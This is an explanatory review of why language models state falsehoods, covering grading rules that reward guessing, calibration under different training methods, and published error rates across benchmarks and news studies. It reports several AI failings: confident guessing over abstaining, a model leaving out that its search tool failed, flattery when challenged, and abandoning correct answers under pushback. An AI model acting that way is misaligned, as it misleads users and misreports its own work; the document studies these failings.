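With 100 million statements, the corrections other than δ lower the minimum from 20% to 18%. With 1,000 statements, the third term is about 2.4, so the bound gives no information.

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text. These assumptions fail in practice, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they do. The proof also assumes that no pattern connects one answer with another. This is true of birthdays, but a model can work out many other facts from related ones.

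Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases but made the model less calibrated, which is consistent with the formula.

The bound applies only to base models, so it doesn't show that chat systems must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reject that conclusion, pointing out that a program could answer some questions with a calculator and a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. The bound also doesn't predict how often any particular chat system will be wrong.

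The proof also leaves out other causes of error. For example, models have often made up books and articles, even though people cite published work in many places, so its singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing such details. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing first, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text, but the proof assumes that this text contains none.

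### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training removes many of a base model's errors, including some conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues explain the confident errors that remain by how developers test finished models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average, so a model can never raise its expected score on these tests by abstaining, however unsure it is.

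The researchers examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. But its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a model could still gain by guessing.

Accuracy can hide how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Of two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini got 20.6% of SimpleQA questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher. But when both models were told that only right answers counted and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

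This part of the argument is less rigorous than the one about pretraining. It proves that guessing raises a model's score, but doesn't show how much that affects the models companies release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Tests matter because developers choose data and training methods that raise test scores. More directly, developers also often use right-or-wrong scores as the reward in post-training.

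### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalize errors and tell the model how large the penalty is. Their rule is a rescaled version of the scoring rule for abstention described earlier. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the chosen threshold. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

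*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) > 0. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds, but the *Nature* version has 3.) If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

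Some school exams have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, because otherwise a model has no information about whether the tester would prefer a guess or an abstention. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at every threshold by guessing more when the penalty is small and less when it is large. They call this behavioral calibration, and testers can check it without asking the model for a confidence figure.

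A test of the idea in February 2026 used four models. For each SimpleQA question, a model wrote two answers, judged whether they were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table compares ordinary answers with answers that went through this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Score, stated penalty of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
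| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the penalty, the check raised every score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated the penalty, and would have scored 0.05 under the same penalty if the question had left it out.

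But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment also involved no training, so it can't show whether developers who adopted these tests would get more reliable models. And as Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

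### What post-training does to calibration

Early evidence suggested that base models were fairly well calibrated and that post-training made them less so. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models for the probability that their answers were true, and found these probabilities informative. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's token probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and much less closely afterward.

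Rewarding a model only for right answers could make it overconfident. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, given the information available to the model, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If developers train the model to imitate right answers, it minimizes its penalty by giving A a probability of 60%. If they instead reward it with one point for each right answer, giving A with probability *q* earns an average of 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) points, which is highest when *q* is 100%. The model then chooses A every time. Its accuracy on these questions is 60%, but the token probability of its answer is close to 100%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues more generally that such rewards lead to overconfidence in this way.

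Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared kinds of training directly. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained three copies on the same data:

- One copy learned to imitate correct answers.
- Another learned through GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.
- The last used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one.

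The researchers measured confidence on seven tests from token probabilities. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

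Imitation improved calibration far more than the other methods, and it also improved resolution. Calibration error fell after both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO reduced AUROC, so the results don't fully support the claim in the paper's summary that both methods made confidence less reliable. The released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that imitation can repair calibration after that training, but not that the training had damaged it.

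Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in calibration error after GRPO to higher accuracy. But on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.4%, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the training examples in which the model had to judge its own answers.

They also show why extreme probabilities are a problem in practice, using a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in its TriviaQA answer fell below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. After imitation training, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

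*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast. Models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate on average than models trained by imitation, but most of the GRPO models' confidence scores stayed close to 1. The type of training may not account for the whole difference, because only the GRPO models reasoned in writing before they answered, which can itself raise token probabilities.

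These results concern token probabilities, which users don't see. The confidence a model states can be too high or too low. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which six models matched three short texts to their authors' ages. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%. Three texts are too few to rank the models, but the result is a reason not to assume that current post-training always produces overconfidence.

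### Rewarding accurate confidence

If rewards for right answers alone encourage overconfidence, developers can include calibration in the reward. Mehul Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model states a confidence *c* from 0 to 1 with each answer. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

The second part is the Brier score for that answer. Consider an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Under ordinary grading, it earns 0.6 points on average, whatever confidence the model states. Under the new rule, it earns 0.20 if the model states 100% confidence and 0.36, the highest average possible, if the model states 60%. A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*² on average, so it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

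A model doesn't learn to abstain under this rule, because *p*² is never negative. If "I don't know" earns zero, a model scores higher by guessing and stating a low confidence. That may be acceptable when the reader sees the stated confidence, but not when an application hides it.

Damani and colleagues reported that their method improved calibration over ordinary reward training without reducing accuracy. A later paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), notes that this training can only learn from confidence values that the model produces. If a model gives 95% confidence to every answer it samples for a question, the rewards differ only by whether the answers are right, so training does not favor a lower number. If all the answers are also wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

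*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that methods that reward accuracy and calibration together trade one against the other, because the two goals can push the model's parameters in opposite directions. It proposes separating the goals and training confidence to match the share of sampled answers to a question that are right. If five of eight are right, the target is 62.5%, which is a steadier signal than whether a single answer is right.

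Xie and colleagues suggest a short round of imitation training after reinforcement learning, but its effect on accuracy depends on the examples used. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the original solutions to a set of school math problems, its accuracy on such problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%, but accuracy on TriviaQA dropped by nearly 2 points. They also caution that the improved confidence scores may not carry over to questions unlike those in the training data.

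### Guessing, hallucination or confabulation

People who broadly accept this account of training still disagree about what to call the resulting errors. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that "hallucination" makes them sound like a bizarre malfunction. He compares them to a student's guesses on an exam. A student who doesn't know who invented something might guess on a multiple-choice question, but would be too embarrassed to make up a whole essay with fake sources. Alexander argues that models learned to guess because training rewarded it, and that they have no such embarrassment to stop them.

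Pretraining penalizes wrong guesses, contrary to the claim in an Astral Codex Ten post that they go unpunished in training. As one reader replied, the penalty is larger the less probability the model gave to the real next token. If the model gives the right name a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6, compared with 2.3 at 10%. Putting nearly all the probability on a wild guess therefore risks a large penalty. The analogy to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers fits right-or-wrong tests and rewards much better than it fits pretraining.

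Other readers preferred "confabulation", the term for people's sincere false memories, because they doubted that a model registers that it is guessing. Some defended "hallucination" because they thought "guess" implied too much awareness. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the blog ipSpace.net, suggests that "hallucination" helps AI companies avoid responsibility for their models' errors.

Some researchers use "confabulation" in a narrower, technical sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that vary arbitrarily between runs. The invented birthdays fit this definition, and "guess" also describes them well. Both words fit less well when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as with the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected. A model that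 has learned a common misconception may assign it a high probability, much like a person who sincerely believes it.

Experiments can partly settle whether a model registers that it is guessing. Alexander writes that features linked to deception become active inside models while they hallucinate. He first wanted to call the errors lies, but friends talked him out of it because the model isn't hiding a better answer. He doesn't name the research, and the activity could have several explanations. For example, features involved in deception may also be involved in writing fiction or role-play.

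There is better evidence that models carry some information about what they know. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the released Qwen3-4B was asked how likely its TriviaQA answers were to be correct. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, it gave the right one the higher probability about 83% of the time. Because the researchers asked for these probabilities only after the model had answered, this doesn't show that the information affected the answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, comes closer to showing such an effect. They found patterns of activity in language models that distinguished names the models knew facts about from names they didn't. By changing this activity, they could make a chat model decline questions about familiar names, or invent facts about unfamiliar names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

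Such a signal could exist without anything like awareness. One reader on Astral Codex Ten cited brain-imaging studies from 2001 and 2004 in which people's brain activity differed between true and false memories, even though they reported both as true. Similarly, a difference inside a model shows that it contains information about what it knows, but not that it is aware of guessing. Ferrando and colleagues' result still gives one practical reason to prefer "guess" to "hallucination". If a model already separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, developers may be able to train it to abstain more often without first teaching it new facts.

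## How often chat systems state falsehoods

Published error rates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, include about 1%, 7%, 49% and 81%, all measured with the model's reasoning switched on. They differ mainly because each is a percentage of something different. In replies to typical ChatGPT requests, about 1.1% of the factual claims were wrong, and 7.3% of the replies contained at least one major error. Aigazine took both figures from an OpenAI system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. On AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 answered 49% of all questions incorrectly, and these made up 81% of the questions it did not get right.

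Most published rates come from one of five kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What counts as an error | Usual denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Recall without search | An answer that contradicts the reference answer | All questions, or only those the model did not get right |
| Answers with search | A wrong answer, or a false claim in a longer reply | Questions, claims or replies |
| Summaries of a supplied text | A statement that the text does not support, even if it is true | Summaries |
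| Citations | A reference that does not exist, or one with wrong details | References |
| News and civic questions | A problem that a journalist or fact checker judges to be serious | Replies |

Few of these tests record how sure the model sounded, so their figures are at best an upper limit on the rate of confident false claims.

### Recall without search

SimpleQA became a standard test of recall after its release in late 2024. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four trial answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The test therefore overstates how often models err on the questions people usually ask, much as trick questions made quiz-takers look worse. GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right, at 29%, but it declined 35% and got 36% wrong.

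A later comparison shows the same thing with two models of similar accuracy. One is o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, and the other is gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI describes as its successor. Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA results for both in September 2025, and the last two rows of the table are derived from those results.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
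| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The older model gave almost three times as many wrong answers, because it hardly ever declined to answer. The newer model's answers were more reliable, but 54% of them were still false. Its error rate is 26% or 33% if other denominators are used.

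Jackson and colleagues designed the AA-Omniscience test to discourage guessing. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the team used models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard. Each model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades the answer. The main score is the percentage of questions the model got right minus the percentage it got wrong. A model that declined every question would score zero, and only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored higher.

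In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The change lowered most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, got 79% right and scored 67, the highest on both measures. The difference between those two numbers is the 12% it got wrong. The table compares it with GPT-5 and with Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the highest score when the test first appeared in November 2025. The table's fourth column excludes partly correct answers.

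| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025 version of the test) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025 version) | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 version) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 made far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus because it answered far more questions correctly. When the models didn't answer correctly, Claude 4.1 Opus gave a false answer about half the time, and Fable 5.2 did so at least as often. The comparison is rough because the models were tested on different sets of questions, but it gives no sign that Fable 5.2, the newer Claude, is better at declining to answer.

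Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, got just over half of the questions right on the older version of the test, but its hallucination rate was 88%. On the newer version, two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they got at most 4% of all questions wrong. They cannot have got much more than 65% right, because with so few errors, a higher accuracy would have put them among the top three scores, which all belong to Fable 5.2 on different settings.

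Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Gemini 4 got 60% right, it would be wrong on 1.6% of questions and score about 58, well below Fable's 67. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer instead of one, Gemini would score about 55 and Fable 43.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and Artificial Analysis listed another, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1% on an earlier version of its leaderboard.

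Artificial Analysis found little sign that models scored well by memorizing the questions. It publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

Anthropic's own tests also separate wrong answers from abstentions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarizes the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview on a set of difficult questions written by people. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

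Newer models do not always make fewer errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

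Testers at Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The reader gets no warning that such an answer might be wrong, and a count of right and wrong answers would not show this problem when the guess was correct.

### Longer replies and the effect of search

Most people do not use chat systems to answer exam questions. OpenAI therefore also measures errors in replies to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with a grading model that can search the web to check them. Aigazine gives these results for three models from 2025:

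| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The error rate for replies is higher than the rate for claims because one reply contains many claims. If a reply makes ten claims, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance that the reply contains at least one error is about 7.7%. Which rate is relevant depends on whether someone plans to rely on the whole reply or needs only a single fact from it.

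News reports sometimes confuse the share of claims that are false with the share of responses that contain a false claim. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reported that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and inferred that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. But ten errors in 100 claims could all occur in one long response or be spread across ten. The 9.6% figure is for the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first, so it does not contradict the lower figure for GPT-5 Thinking.

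OpenAI has since used a harder test, reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then measured how often the new model made any error in the same conversations and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, and the difference was largest when the models had little time to reason.

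OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in everyday use. The way it chose them may also exaggerate the improvement. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, the test includes some questions because Sol got them wrong. A new model that made as many errors overall, but on different questions, would look better than Sol on this test.

When a model can search the web, a memory test instead measures how well it finds and reads the right page. Without search, GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 61% incorrectly. In *New tools for building agents* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o search preview, a version that looks up answers on the web, answered 90% correctly, which leaves at most 10% answered incorrectly. Search may not account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI had adapted the model for the task.

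SimpleQA also suits search unusually well. Its question writers had to support each answer with web pages, so a model that searches competently can find nearly all the answers. Search is less reliable for questions about recent events or recently changed rules, because the web also contains outdated pages.

A model may also fail to search and not mention it. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a search, but the search tool was unavailable. On the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out of its final message about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. A reader of such an answer could easily assume that the model had looked up the facts.

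### Summaries and citations

When a chat system summarizes a text supplied by the user, any statement the text does not support counts as an error, even if it is true. A faithful summary of a false article counts as correct. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, covers a leaderboard that counts errors this way, alongside AA-Omniscience.

The company Vectara runs the leaderboard. It has each model summarize a set of documents using only the information in them, then uses a smaller model trained for this purpose to check whether each summary agrees with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that don't agree, not counting documents the model declined to summarize.

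When summarizing Vectara's original set of short documents, the best models of 2025 had hallucination rates below 2%. In November 2025 the company switched to a set of more than 7,700 articles, some of them much longer, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had rates above 10%. A model's rate could therefore rise severalfold just because the texts changed. Users also can't infer from a low rate on summaries how often the same model invents facts without a source text.

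The measured rate of fake citations depends on whether a reference with a mistake counts as fake. *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (Mallett, 2025) appears to describe work by Jake Linardon and colleagues in *JMIR Mental Health*. The researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and checked all 176 references.

Linardon and colleagues found that 35 of the references, or 20%, did not exist. Another 64 referred to real publications but contained errors, such as a wrong DOI (the code that identifies a publication online). Together, the two groups make up 56% of the references, which matches the headline only if "fabricates" includes getting a detail wrong. A reader can often still find a real article when its reference contains a mistake.

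GPT-4o invented about 6% of its references on major depression, but nearly 30% of those on binge eating disorder and on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less. This fits the argument that models err more on facts that appear rarely in their training text. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, especially those that search for references instead of recalling them.

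### News and public information

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest studies of how chat systems answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed replies in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The EBU and BBC report that 45% of the replies had at least one significant issue, though not necessarily a false statement. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of replies. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*, these replies had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% of all replies had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

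At least 25% of the replies therefore had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem. The 20% is the closest figure in the study to a rate of serious falsehoods, but it is not exact, because wrongly attributing a claim to a broadcaster is also a false statement and the study counts it under sourcing.

Gemini also had a large effect on the total, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its replies, compared with below 25% for each of the other assistants. If all four answered the same number of questions, Gemini contributed 18 of the total's 31 percentage points.

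ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 81% of the replies had some problem when minor ones are included. It also reports that 51% of replies to questions about BBC news had significant issues in a BBC study from February 2025, compared with 37% in the later study. The later study's overall figure of 45% is not comparable with the 51% because it includes other broadcasters. All of these results predate the models of 2026.

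In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test in which its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the replies by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

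The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. They also credited their sources inconsistently, and one stopped answering coherently.

Several chat systems also gave one nation's rule as if it applied throughout the UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such errors are hard to classify because the answer may be true in England and false in Scotland, and a grader has to decide whether to call it wrong or incomplete. An outdated answer was once true, so the model may be able to cite a genuine source for it. Someone who acts on either kind of error could miss a benefit or a deadline, even though neither is an outright invention like a made-up birthday.

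TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on what appears to be the same test, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to the report, their answers tended to be incomplete, lacking in context or weakly sourced.

Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 replies per chatbot. That is enough to see whether answers change from day to day, but 22 questions are too few to establish how often chatbots are wrong about public information in general.

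Results can also depend on the topic. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims. Long-standing questions about voting or asylum have official pages that a model can learn from or look up. There may be little reliable text about a fake image that has only just appeared, but this does not explain the errors that continued after Full Fact published its articles.

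Reports on specialist subjects often leave the denominator or the conditions unclear. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. If that figure includes refusals and incomplete replies, the share of false answers is smaller, and the headline is too strong.

IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London. All the models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back, and accuracy on policy analysis was only 33.8%. The pushback result reveals a serious weakness, but it measures how models respond to a persistent user, so it can't be compared with the error rate for questions asked once.

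### Whether errors are rarer and harder to spot

In May 2026, the Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less but that their remaining errors are more convincing and harder to catch.

There is good evidence that errors have become rarer on comparable tests. The share of answers about BBC news with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% during 2025. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, 46% of the answers the top-scoring model gave were wrong. A year later the figure for the top-scoring model was 13%, although the questions had become harder. The fall has not been steady, since GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5 on OpenAI's test, and Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5.

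The evidence that errors are harder to spot is much weaker. Axios relies mainly on Dan Klein, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition. Klein calls the systems "plausibility engines" because developers optimize them for goals other than truth, such as speed and user satisfaction. This is a reason to expect convincing errors, but it doesn't measure how many people miss them.

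Axios also cites several studies that are less directly relevant. In one, Yale researchers found that AI-written drafts of medical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Omissions can be harder to notice than false statements. As Axios describes it, the study did not compare older and newer tools.

In a Harvard study, the more consultants challenged a model's mistakes, the more it responded with persuasion, including flattery. The models in the climate test backed down when challenged, even when they had been right. Together, the studies suggest that arguing with a model is a poor way to check whether its answer is true. Neither study measured whether errors have become harder to detect over time.

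A direct test would show people answers from an older and a newer model and compare the share of each model's errors that they catch. Researchers would need to identify the errors beforehand, ask both models the same questions, and keep the answers similar in length and style. If the newer model wrote longer replies, people might miss more of its errors for that reason alone.

One result described earlier supports the claim for language models, though not for people. The larger models that Tan and colleagues tested repeated a greater share of their remaining errors every time, and a consistency check misses such errors. The number of these repeated errors had grown only slightly, if at all.

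Errors also become harder to find as they become rarer, even if each one is as easy to recognize as before. If 46% of a model's answers are wrong, someone who checks two at random has about a 70% chance of finding an error. If 13% are wrong, the same person has to check five to have about a 50% chance. People who check several answers and find nothing wrong may stop checking, as Axios warns, and miss errors they could easily have caught.

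## How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

Readers who can't check every answer could ask the model how sure it is of each one. This helps only if the model states lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Some models do this well on some tests, but others state nearly the same confidence in both.

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published one of the broadest tests, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

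### From reading tests to logic puzzles

Results differ widely between the sets in that average. The table shows five of the sets for OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and GPT-o3, which reasons in writing before it answers.

| Question set | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-o3 right | GPT-o3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| Reading test | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
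| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Logic puzzles | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| Rating supplied answers | 52% | 76% | 52% | 54% |

GPT-4o was underconfident by 14 points on the reading test and overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles. This is the same hard-easy effect that psychologists found in people, and Michael and colleagues also explain it partly by noise in the confidence reports. The puzzles were not hard for GPT-o3, which was underconfident on all four sets it had to answer itself. Its confidence was between 76% and 83% on these sets and lowest on the reading test, where it got nearly everything right.

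For the last set, the researchers gave each model a short passage, a question and an answer. They told the model the answer was its own and asked only how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were false. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave these answers a mean confidence of 60%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, gave them 96%.

The results for the logic puzzles are less certain than the others. Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 questions, out of 230, that got a usable reply from every model.

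### Guessing an age at death

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to isolate the effect of difficulty, which is hard to do by comparing different tests because a logic puzzle differs from a reading question in many other ways. Every LifeEval question has the same form, giving a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the person's age at death and estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

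In one example from the paper, an American man has lived to at least 25. The sample reply guesses that he will die at 78 and gives a 35% chance that this is within five years. The researchers don't need to know when any real person died, because US government life tables give the chance of dying at each age. For a guess *g* and a margin of *r* years, the true probability of success is:

sum over ages from *g* − *r* to *g* + *r* of (chance of reaching that age) × (chance of dying at that age)

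The tables also show the best possible guess for each question and how likely it is to succeed. Someone who always made the best guess would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the best guess's chance of success, so the researchers can vary it by changing the margin or the starting age.

With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and their true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest margins, while confidence rose by only 46.

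| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Chat models and reasoning models guessed ages almost equally well, so the difference in calibration came almost entirely from their confidence. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, was the extreme case, giving roughly 80% confidence whether the margin was one year or 20. Its overconfidence rose by 0.996 points for every point of added difficulty, and a model that always gave the same confidence would show a rise of about one point. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the rise was 0.05 points.

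Reasoning may not account for all of this difference, because the two groups also differ in size and age. Some models may also have memorized the life tables, which are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the test, look for signs of this in the replies. It found strong signs in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and half of GPT-o3's, but in fewer than 1% of those from the two Claude reasoning models. In the 692 replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7 that showed no sign of memorization, ECE was still 0.037, lower than any chat model's.

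LifeEval tests whether a model can work out a probability from what it knows about a population, which is different from recognizing that a remembered fact may be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.06 on LifeEval, compared with 0.33 on the logic puzzles and 0.45 when it rated the supplied answers.

### Medical exam questions

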